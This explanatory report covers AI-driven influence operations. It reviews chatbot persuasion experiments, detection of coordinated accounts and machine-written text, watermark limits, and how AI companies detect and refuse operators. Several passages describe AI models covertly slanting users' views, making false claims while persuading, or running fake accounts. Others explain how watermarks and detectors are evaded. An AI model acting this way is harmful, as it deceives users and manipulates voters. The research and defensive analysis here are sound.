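Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 2,306 Americans and randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland shifted by up to 10 points (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). Americans may have moved less because most had already made up their minds about Trump.

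News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in 25 American participants, and one in ten in the other two countries, said their voting intention had changed after talking with a chatbot. About a third of the American effect remained a month later. All the participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. The researchers told the models to stick to facts, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims than the others in all three countries.

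Studies can measure actions as well as opinions and intentions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could persuade British adults in conversation to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

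The approaches that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. Telling the model to rely on facts about the issue changed opinions the most but added the fewest signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a mixture of techniques). The researchers compared only eight strategies in that experiment and 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first, so they could have missed a moderate link between the two effects. But opinions changed mostly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. An operator who wants a crowd at a rally, as the Internet Research Agency did in Houston, may not need to change anyone's mind, and a survey of opinions would not detect that kind of success.

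### Outside the survey

The researchers paid their participants, whereas a commuter who sees a fake resident's post about a bridge isn't paid to read it, let alone to argue with the fake resident about it for nine minutes.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end, as in a normal survey experiment.

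The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the estimated shifts would have been 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

In the secret version, the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who received at least one argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical conversation devoted 54 words to basic income, compared with 212 in the open version. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

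This experiment imitated a chatbot company that secretly slants its product, so it isn't a direct test of fake accounts. An operator with fake accounts can raise any subject at any time, but readers probably give a stranger's post less attention and trust than they give a chatbot they have used for a month. Someone who asks a chatbot about a planted rumour has already chosen the subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to raise it. But such questions are probably rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

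Readers outside the survey also hear from other people. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), the warning experiment described earlier, gives some idea of how much one competing message can do. The stronger warning that the model was biased reduced its correction of people's misconceptions by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the milder one reduced it by 23%. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued back, but most of the effect remained. A real opponent could cast doubt on the source and also offer as many facts for the other side.

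The effects of persuasion fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later with people who had talked to debaters, canvassers or models, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. Operators can repeat their message, but it isn't clear how much that helps. The weekly surveys in the basic income experiment showed no sign of a growing effect.

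### What the 2016 study can rule out

The best evidence on a real operation still comes from the Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American users several times during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. It found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in users' opinions, polarisation or votes.

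The effect was probably small because exposure was limited and concentrated. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical user saw none. People who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, so the agency was largely promoting Trump to people who were going to vote for him anyway.

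These results make it very unlikely that the Russian tweets changed the opinions of a large share of American Twitter users, but they can't rule out a small effect. As a rough guide, an ordinary poll of 1,496 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and presidential elections can be decided by less. The results also provide little evidence about the most exposed users, because 1% of the sample is only 15 people.

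Eady and colleagues also couldn't randomly assign people to see Russian tweets, so they compared people who differed in many other ways. A difference they hadn't measured could hide a real effect or create a false one. Their data don't cover the agency's work on Facebook and Instagram, or the emails that Russia stole and leaked, which reached the public through the press. The research centre behind the study says the Russian effort it examined "may still have had consequences". The agency's staff wrote their posts by hand, so the study can't show what a campaign with persuasive chatbots would do, though a chatbot would have the same trouble finding an audience.

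### From readers to changed minds

These findings can go into a rough estimate. Suppose the construction company's posts say that the old bridge is unsafe. They reach 100,000 people, 20% of whom read the text. Among those readers, the share who believe the claim rises by 3 percentage points, compared with similar people who didn't read it. The campaign has then persuaded

100,000 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 600 people

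| Scenario | Reached | Read or talk | Rise in belief | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 20% | 3 points | 600 |
| Little distribution | 1,000 | 20% | 3 points | 6 |
| Wide distribution | 1,000,000 | 20% | 3 points | 6,000 |
| Few people read | 100,000 | 5% | 3 points | 150 |
| Everybody reads | 100,000 | 100% | 3 points | 3,000 |
| Weaker text | 100,000 | 20% | 1 point | 200 |
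| Much more persuasive text | 100,000 | 20% | 12 points | 2,400 |
| Long conversations | 100,000 | 1% | 12 points | 120 |

Because the three numbers multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, but some can change more than others in practice. The share of readers can't rise more than fivefold from 20%, and going from 3 points to 12 is only a fourfold improvement. Reach varies far more, as the six Rybar tweets showed. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that exposure to digital content in general varies much more than its persuasiveness. Most operators would therefore gain more from a better distributor than from a better model.

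The last row shows why the impressive results for chatbots may not help a campaign much. Conversation makes the message four times as persuasive here, but if only one person in a hundred is willing to talk, the campaign persuades 120 people instead of the 600 it would persuade with ordinary posts. A chatbot would have to get 5% of the people it reached to talk at length to match the posts.

The 600 is probably too high, because view counts can include the operation's own accounts and real viewers may already agree. Beliefs also fade. If 14% of the effect remained after several months, as in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, 84 of the 600 would still believe the claim. But 84 votes could still settle a town's decision about a bridge.

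### Do these operations matter?

Sceptics have good evidence for doubting that influence operations change mass opinion. Political scientists have long found that election campaigns change few votes, even when the campaigners are professionals working in the open. Russian posts made up a tiny part of what people saw in 2016, and most operations in recent threat reports barely spread beyond their own accounts. When Velez and colleagues tested persuasion outside a survey, the effect was about nine-tenths smaller. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy, but that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

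People who worry about influence operations reply that opinion surveys look for the wrong kind of harm. Among other things, they argue that fake accounts erode trust. A reader who learns that a hundred neighbours were invented may stop believing the real ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison found some evidence that a short message can damage trust in a source. Their stronger warning about political bias lowered people's general trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, although it contained only facts. Surveys can therefore measure trust, but it is hard to blame a decline on any particular operation when scandals, hostile politicians and alarming news about fake accounts, including exaggerated claims about the threat, could all have contributed.

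The argument that national surveys miss effects on small groups is stronger. Suppose an operation targets a community of 50,000 people in a country with 250 million adults. A national sample of 1,496 would include an average of 0.3 people from that community. The operation could win over half the community without the survey detecting it. Researchers would have to survey that community specifically, and they would need to know about the operation early enough to question people before it started.

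The best reason to take these operations seriously is the harm they can do to the people they target. The Chinese law-enforcement programme tried to wear down individual dissidents, and the radio station in the Central African Republic published a charity consultant's photograph and called him a spy. Both operations could do harm without persuading the general public. A dissident may stop posting because of a few hundred abusive messages that nobody else reads, and an accusation can be dangerous even if only one police officer believes it. Opinion polls would not detect these harms. Researchers could instead interview the targets and check whether they posted less, lost their accounts or gave up their work after the campaign began.

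## Finding coordinated accounts and machine-written text

Investigators have to find an influence operation before anyone can measure its reach or interview its targets. AI companies can look at what their users type, but outside researchers have only the posts and whatever the platform reveals about the accounts, so they look for accounts that behave too much alike or text that a machine probably wrote.

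### Comparing accounts in pairs

A single fake account posing as a local resident to praise a new bridge is hard to tell from a real one, but a hundred of them stand out if they all share the same obscure web pages. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into what is now the standard method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*.

Researchers begin with a guess about what the operators do, such as sharing the same links. They record every account's links and drop accounts with too few to judge. They then give rare links more weight, because half the town may share a newspaper story but hardly anyone shares a page from a construction company's website. One common weight is

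weight = ln(1 + *N*/*n*)

where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that shared the link. Multiplying each account's counts by these weights gives it a list of numbers, and the cosine formula compares two such lists:

similarity = Σ *xᵢyᵢ* / (√Σ*xᵢ*² · √Σ*yᵢ*²)

Here *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the two accounts' weighted counts for link *i*. The result is 0 if the accounts have no links in common and 1 if they share the same links in the same proportions.

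Suppose 500 of 1,000 accounts shared a newspaper article, which gives it a weight of ln 3, or 1.1. Five shared a page about the bridge and another five shared a cycling blog, so the page and the blog each have a weight of ln 201, or 5.3.

| Account | Newspaper article | Bridge page | Cycling blog | Weighted counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1, 5.3, 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.2, 5.3, 0 |
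| Carla | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1, 0, 5.3 |

For Anna and Ben, the similarity is (1.1 × 2.2 + 5.3 × 5.3) / (5.41 × 5.74) = 0.98. Anna and Carla have only the newspaper article in common, and their similarity is 1.21 / (5.41 × 5.41) = 0.04, compared with 0.5 without the weights. The similarity between Ben and Carla is 0.08.

Two shared links are not enough to show that accounts are coordinated. When Pacheco and colleagues studied tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria, they required at least ten retweets per account and kept only the strongest 0.5% of the connections between accounts. They treated each group that was still connected as a cluster. One cluster retweeted praise of the White Helmets and another retweeted attacks on them. Someone then has to read the posts, partly because keeping a fixed percentage of connections always leaves some clusters, even if no accounts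 are coordinated.

### Busy people and real campaigners

Very active accounts look similar by chance. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) estimated how much similarity to expect from chance alone. In effect, they shuffled the hashtags among the accounts, keeping each account as active and each hashtag as popular as before, and compared the real similarities with 100,000 random ones. In data on a Cuban operation, the similarity expected by chance was typically about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used ten hashtags, and above 0.9 for two that had each used 500. Two pairs of accounts had nearly the same real similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than half the time for the busier pair.

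This correction doesn't help with people who post alike for legitimate reasons. In tweets from one day before the 2018 American midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags. The largest cluster had 404 accounts, all using the app "Backfire Trump", which called for stricter gun laws. If the account owners had signed up because they agreed with that message, this was a coordinated campaign by real people. Strangers can also post identical messages by using the share button on a news website.

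*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination. This is why Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, describe accounts from the 2019 British election only as coordinated. Their data could not show whether the people behind the accounts were genuine. To call a cluster inauthentic, an investigator needs separate evidence of deception, such as a stolen photograph or a false location.

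### When every post has different words

In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to use models such as GPT-2 to reword their posts. This is one reason they compared hashtags instead of sentences. A paraphrase shares few phrases with the original, and a translation may share none.

For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, posted from March to August 2025 during the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then added fake campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to their copy of the data. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each fake channel and, in most campaigns, four more that pushed an invented story. Because they had planted the campaigns themselves, they knew which channels were fake.

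Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | Score | Harder campaign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Paraphrased posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Same link in the posts | 1.00 | No link | About 0.5 |
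| Posting times | All within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Paraphrases with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One a day, vague claims | 0.87–0.94 |

The last detector uses a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. The detector then compares the lists using cosine similarity. It found campaigns that mixed Russian and English as easily as campaigns in one language.

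Despite scores of 0.87 and 0.94 for quiet campaigns, the results would be little use to an analyst, because on average one or none of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones, and these errors fell mostly on certain groups. It flagged 29% of the channels that aggregate open-source news and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The wording detector made different mistakes, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels in the first two weeks of the war between Israel and Iran. Outlets that repeat the same news agencies look like a campaign, and a platform that removed channels on this evidence would silence some political groups more than others.

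The perfect scores are probably higher than they would be against real operations. The model wrote the fake channels' ordinary posts from the same day's headlines, mostly from Russian state outlets, so the posts may have been less varied than a real channel's. Real operators also often use accounts with a long history.

The detectors did much worse when Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where one language model wrote for all the ordinary channels. The meaning detector scored only 0.57 to 0.61. The main problem was that the simulated channels already resembled each other about 40 times as much as real channels did. The fake channels also published more ordinary posts in the simulation, which hid the campaign better. Real platforms may become more like the simulation if more people write their posts with the same few models.

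### Apps, old names and posting habits

An operator who rewords every post still has to publish it with software. Twitter used to record which app had sent each tweet, and Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, examined these records for 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. They found that accounts in 12 seemingly unrelated campaigns, from Catalonia to Saudi Arabia, had used 48 apps with names made up of "erased" and a number. The campaigns probably rented the same posting service. Other operators disguised their software. One gave its app the name of a real product, "Tweetbot for iOS", but replaced the *O* with a Greek letter.

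Shared software can point to a common supplier even when the operators are unconnected. It can also link innocent people. Pote and colleagues gave a family of online games access to a test account, and the app followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four posts without asking. Anyone who played could therefore end up in a suspicious cluster. Adding app records to a standard detector improved it modestly but consistently. X (formerly Twitter) has since stopped providing these records.

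Account histories can also reveal an operation. On Twitter, users can change an account's public name, but its internal number stays the same. Pacheco and colleagues found seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, that were passed among six accounts, apparently to collect donations from both sides.

Timing still helps catch careless operators, like the agency whose sites published near-identical articles about Congo within three minutes. But some operators may be getting more careful. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes thousands of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X between 2024 and 2026. By the end, they were posting half as much, and more slowly. More of the pro-Russian accounts went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would. These accounts went from using a median of two languages to six, and the share of their original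 posts with pictures more than quadrupled. Operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns instead of opening many new ones.

Two Six is a vendor that builds detection models, so it has a commercial interest in reporting threats that simple tools can't catch. It infers AI use from these changes and calls it only probable. The published summary also doesn't compare the accounts with ordinary users, whose habits may have changed too. But some of the findings make the threat look smaller, which doesn't serve the company's interest. Most of the accounts got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts, and the number of fake accounts did not grow much.

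### How trolls behave on Reddit

Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, ignored what accounts wrote and looked at what they did next. They studied 12,064 Reddit users between 2015 and 2018, of whom 99 belonged to the Internet Research Agency according to Reddit. For every account, they recorded 12 kinds of situation, such as having just received a hostile reply, and six possible actions, such as waiting, starting a thread or disagreeing with someone. The simplest version of their method calculates

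*P*(action | situation) = times the account took that action in that situation / times it acted in that situation

If an account acted ten times after receiving a hostile reply, and seven of those times it disagreed with someone, its probability of disagreeing after a hostile reply is 0.7. Each account has 72 such probabilities, and a classifier learns which patterns belong to trolls.

The researchers compared this with a classifier that used the text of the posts. Their measure, macro-F1, balances missed trolls against false alarms, and 100% is perfect. The best version of the behavioural method scored 94.9%, simple counting 93.9%, and the text classifier 91.2%. The advantage over the text classifier was much larger for new accounts. After only three actions, counting scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%.

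The trolls seldom talked with other users. Half of them mostly started threads and another third mostly commented on the opening post, while ordinary users replied much more. The trolls also posted in bursts, and a quarter of their actions came within a minute of the previous one, twice the rate for ordinary users. The method consistently missed three accounts that replied a lot. These may have been the staff's personal accounts, or Reddit may have wrongly identified them as trolls. In a simulation of stolen accounts, the behavioural method lost its advantage once half of the actions came from the original owner.

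All 99 trolls worked for one organisation and wrote by hand. They avoided replying to strangers, perhaps because it takes an employee time, but an AI agent can do it at almost no cost. Newer operations, such as the commercial network in which Claude decided when to comment, may therefore lack the habits that exposed the Russian staff.

### Why most alarms can be false

Schneider and colleagues tested their method on equal numbers of trolls and ordinary users. Real platforms have far more ordinary users than trolls, so a method that scores well on this test could still flag more ordinary users than trolls when used on a platform.

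Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fake. A detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 real accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fake accounts | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 real accounts | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The detector flags 10,940 accounts, of which only 950 are fake. So 8.7% of its flags are right, although it classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly. If the platform banned every flagged account, it would ban more than ten real people for every fake account. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one real account in a thousand.

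A macro-F1 of 95% on a balanced sample corresponds roughly to catching 95% of trolls and wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. On this platform, fewer than 2% of such a detector's flags would be correct. Two Six reports that 86% of its models' flags were correct on average, but that figure applies to X as a whole only if fakes were as rare in its tests as they are on X.

Investigators can improve these odds with a second check. If the 10,940 flagged accounts go through another detector that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about 903 fakes and 100 real accounts remain flagged, so 90% of the flags are right. But detectors often make the same mistakes. Tests of links and timing will both flag a group of real activists who post the same links at the same hour. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, and a person should review the result before anyone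 loses an account.

### Detectors and watermarks for AI text

The most common detectors of AI text are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable the text is to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. Both kinds are less reliable on short texts, such as a 20-word post, and on machine-written text that has been edited. They can also flag a post by a real person who used ChatGPT to correct their English, even though the opinion is their own.

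A statistical watermark is a pattern that the AI company adds on purpose. In one well-known design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, with a new split every time, and the model slightly favours words from the "green" half. Readers don't notice. Anyone with the key can count the green words and calculate

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

where *T* is the number of words and *G* is the number of green ones. Ordinary text is about half green, so *z* is usually close to zero.

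Suppose the model picks green words 75% of the time. A 200-word article has 150 green words where chance would give 100, so *z* is 7.1, which would almost never happen by chance. If someone rewrites half of the article, about 125 green words remain and *z* falls to 3.5, which is still strong evidence. But a 20-word post has only 15 green words where chance would give 10, and *z* is 2.2. About 2% of ordinary posts would score at least that high, or 20,000 in every million.

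Translation normally destroys this kind of watermark because it replaces all the words. Someone who uses an open-weight model can leave the watermark out, and outsiders can't test for one without the key. An investigator who finds a watermark therefore has good evidence that a model wrote the text, but can conclude very little from not finding one.

### How much real disinformation is machine-written?

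Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speculation*, ran two trained detectors on existing collections of real posts and articles. Their main collection contains social media posts that professional fact-checkers had examined, about 25,000 per year from 2021 to 2023. To be cautious, they counted a text as machine-written only if one detector was completely certain that it was and the other wasn't completely certain that it was human-written. They also ignored one detector's results in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, because it had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts in those languages.

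The share of flagged posts rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in early 2024. In a separate sample of tweets about the American election, the share rose from 0.44% in January 2024 to 2.39% in November.

Macko and colleagues conclude that models wrote or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts, because at least 93% of their detectors' flags were right on test data. This is the base-rate mistake. Between 50% and 89% of the texts in those tests were machine-written, so there were few human texts to flag by mistake. When nearly all the texts are human, false alarms make up far more of the flags. A better estimate is

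machine-written share = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

where *q* is the share of texts flagged, *f* the share of human texts wrongly flagged and *t* the share of machine texts caught. Their five tests give very different values for *f* and *t*, and so very different answers for 2023.

| Test data | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts caught | Resulting estimate for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI (mixed sources) | 0.25% | 52% | 3.1% |
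| MULTITuDE (news) | 0.93% | 74% | 1.3% |
| MultiSocial (social media) | 1.08% | 50% | 1.6% |
| MIX (mixed sources) | 4.76% | 69% | None |
| SemEval (essays and news) | 5.79% | 99% | None |

"None" means false alarms alone could account for every flag. The social media test is the closest match to the real posts. With its error rates, the estimate is close to the published 1.7%, but only about 43% of the flags would be right, so accusations against particular posters based on these flags would be wrong more often than not.

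The estimated increase in machine-written text is more reliable than the estimated share in either year. If the detectors had the same error rates in 2021 and 2023, the false alarms largely cancel out when the two shares are subtracted, and the machine-written share rose by 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on which test's error rates are used. However, the mix of languages and topics may have changed between the two years, which could have changed the error rates.

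These results don't show how much of the text came from influence operations. In a collection of election news, the detectors flagged only slightly more of the fake articles as machine-written (3.3%) than of the real ones (2.6%). The newest texts in the study are from 2024, and the share of machine-written text is probably higher now.

### Testing on operations already caught

To test a detector, researchers need accounts they know to be fake, and most of these come from the platforms. DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that platforms often used to release data on operations they had removed, and that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of such operations between 2019 and 2024.

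Researchers also need ordinary accounts for comparison. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) combines 26 operations that a platform had removed with 303,000 accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same days. An earlier study had concluded that 13 governments were coordinating their operations with one another, but *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) made 197 comparisons with ordinary users who discussed the same subjects and found no statistically significant coordination between any two governments. Accounts from Qatar's operation and from one run by Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed to retweet each other suspiciously often, but ordinary users interacted in much the same way.

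The ordinary accounts may include fakes that nobody has caught. If a detector finds one, it counts as a false alarm, so a detector that is better than the platform at finding fakes can get a worse score. Seckin and colleagues give the example of cryptocurrency spammers who happened to use the same hashtag as an operation. The data also include the fake accounts' whole history but only certain days of the ordinary accounts' activity, and a detector could learn to recognise that difference instead of the deception.

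A method with a good average score can also fail on individual operations. Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine of these operations, and its best version averaged 0.75 on the same scale as the Telegram detectors. It was almost perfect on a Venezuelan operation but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. The results leave out about half of the fake accounts in the nine operations because they had done too little for the method to score them.

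Researchers can make these tests harder by training a detector on some operations and testing it on others, or by planting campaigns, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did. Neither method measures how many real operations everyone has missed. Researchers could estimate that with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one detector finds 60 fake accounts, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second detector found half of the first one's fakes, so it probably found about half of all the fakes, which suggests a total of 100. Together the two lists contain 80 accounts, so about 20 are still missing. This works only if the detectors miss accounts independently. But operators who are careful about links are probably careful about timing too, so both detectors would tend to miss the same accounts, and the true number missing would be higher than 20.

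## How AI companies detect and refuse this use

AI companies can often detect an influence operation before it posts anything, because operators type their plans, drafts and reports into a chatbot. The companies' models can also refuse to help.

### What an AI company can and can't see

The user who generated the Rybar tweets also asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell. According to OpenAI, these included running accounts on X and Telegram, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, and paid articles in French-language media. In another prompt, the user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

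A platform could not have learned any of this from the tweets. But OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals, and it doesn't know whether anyone bought the services.

Anthropic says it often sees an operation while the operators are still building it, but can no longer observe it directly once it is live. It then relies on public posts, press reports and data from other companies.

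| Evidence | AI company | Social media platform |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, drafts and reports to superiors | Yes, if the operator uses its model | Rarely |
| The same instructions repeated for weeks | Yes | No |
| Who controls the accounts that post | Only if the operator reveals it | Often, from logins and page settings |
| Views, shares and complaints | Only public figures | Yes |
| Work done with another company's model | Rarely | Only the finished post |

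An AI company may also see only part of how an operation makes its content. The user who wrote the "No Bell" articles about Africa asked ChatGPT for image descriptions to use in Google's Gemini. Another time, the user had ChatGPT alter a picture that seemed to come from Gemini, and the altered version became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya.

### From the first signal to a ban

An investigation can start with a classifier (a program that flags conversations likely to break the rules) or with an investigator already studying a region. Anthropic found the Malaysian platform and the Russian state media accounts through its own detection systems, and it found LKM's fake newsrooms during wider work on influence operations. Other investigations started with outside tips, such as All Eyes on Wagner's about the Central African radio station and Meta's about "No Bell".

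Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same operator. The Bangladeshi operator kept switching Claude accounts, but the program always requested the same batch, which few other customers would request repeatedly. Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected the accounts, but it says it built new detection methods around the operation's behaviour.

The companies then search the internet for the text. OpenAI found that X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar had posted exact copies of the Rybar user's comments. Two of the Telegram posts quoted two others, as if the channels were picking up each other's views, but all four came from a single batch by one person. Exact matching fails once somebody edits the text. Anthropic found one exact match for the former Sputnik Moldova editor's output, a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but the headlines in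 RIA Novosti differed slightly from Claude's.

Investigators also try to establish who the operators are. The Iranian operators had named their employers in conversation, but a user could invent an employer, so Anthropic checked the operators' roles against public sources. For the Bina Observatory, it also used technical data from the account.

Finally, the company bans the accounts and usually shares what it found with the platforms concerned. A ban doesn't necessarily end the operation. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts, and hopes its new detection methods will catch them.

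### Why one request is rarely enough

A model that refused every request an influence operator might make would be useless for much ordinary work. For example, a user might ask for 50 short posts, each in the voice of a different resident who supports a new bridge. The user may work for the construction company, but could also be a novelist, a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda, or an advertising agency testing slogans. The purpose of a request to translate an article into Spanish is even harder to infer.

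The rest of the account's history makes it easier to tell these users apart. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds that the account belongs to an operation:

new odds = old odds × (how common the behaviour is among operators / how common it is among other users)

Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an operator, and operators are 20 times as likely as other users to ask for posts in 50 voices. The odds that an account making this request belongs to an operator are then about 1 to 500, so banning it would almost certainly be a mistake. If the user repeats the request every morning for a month, which operators are 10 times as likely to do, the odds rise to 1 to 50. If the user then asks for help with a report to a manager on which fake residents got the most replies, and operators are 100 times as likely to ask for this, the odds rise to 2 to 1.

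Even 2 to 1 is too high, because these pieces of evidence overlap, as the signals from fake-account detectors do. An advertising agency that asks for 50 posts may well do so every day and report the results. So a person should read the conversations before the company bans anyone.

Company staff may read the conversations of innocent people. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that its monitoring has privacy safeguards and clear review processes, but users cannot verify much of this.

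### China's "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI describes the plan in detail. The user wanted to:

- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi
- criticise Takaichi's position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents
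- stir up complaints about the cost of living
- accuse Takaichi of far-right leanings
- direct anger at American tariffs, to distract from relations with China
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending requests for a while. At the end of the month, after Takaichi had become prime minister, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report covered the first five topics but not Inner Mongolia, and the user claimed in it that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support.

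The report also included a hashtag that means "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found memes that accused Takaichi of far-right connections or complained about the effect of tariffs on Japanese farming. Many of the accounts that posted them were created in late October. In November, a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag appeared with the same memes. One YouTube channel used both versions on copies of the same video, so the same people had probably corrected their Japanese. OpenAI saw no sign that its models had made any of this material.

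Hardly anyone responded to it, and the tweets and Pixiv posts typically got no reactions at all.

The reports described a much larger programme, which the user called "cyber special operations". According to one report, 300 operators worked on it in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user referred to more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. In one case, operators supposedly posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements broke the law. In another, they forged documents from an American county court to get a social media account removed, though they apparently never finished the attempt.

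OpenAI couldn't confirm most of this, but it found public traces of some of the claims. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on such a hoax in 2023. The user also mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. In May 2024, OpenAI had exposed a site with that name in its logo and linked it to Spamouflage, a network that Meta attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

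One X account connected the campaign against Takaichi with the older harassment. It posted the hashtag in November 2025, and its only earlier activity was nine replies that January to a tweet by the dissident Li Ying. The replies insulted Li and Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group.

### Refusal and open-weight models

OpenAI's refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign. The user had chosen the topics before asking for help, and probably had access to other models. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but nothing would have prevented the teams from doing so.

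The refusal may have made the campaign slightly worse, since a good model would probably have caught the awkward hashtag before anyone posted it. But the refusal can't account for much of the lack of engagement, because "Nine–emdash Line" used ChatGPT to write its posts and was hardly more successful. According to the user, the platforms also removed many of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days.

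AI companies also can't monitor operators who switch to open-weight models. OpenAI learned about the programme only because the user kept asking its model to edit reports. If the user had edited those with a local model too, OpenAI might never have connected the hashtag with the police.

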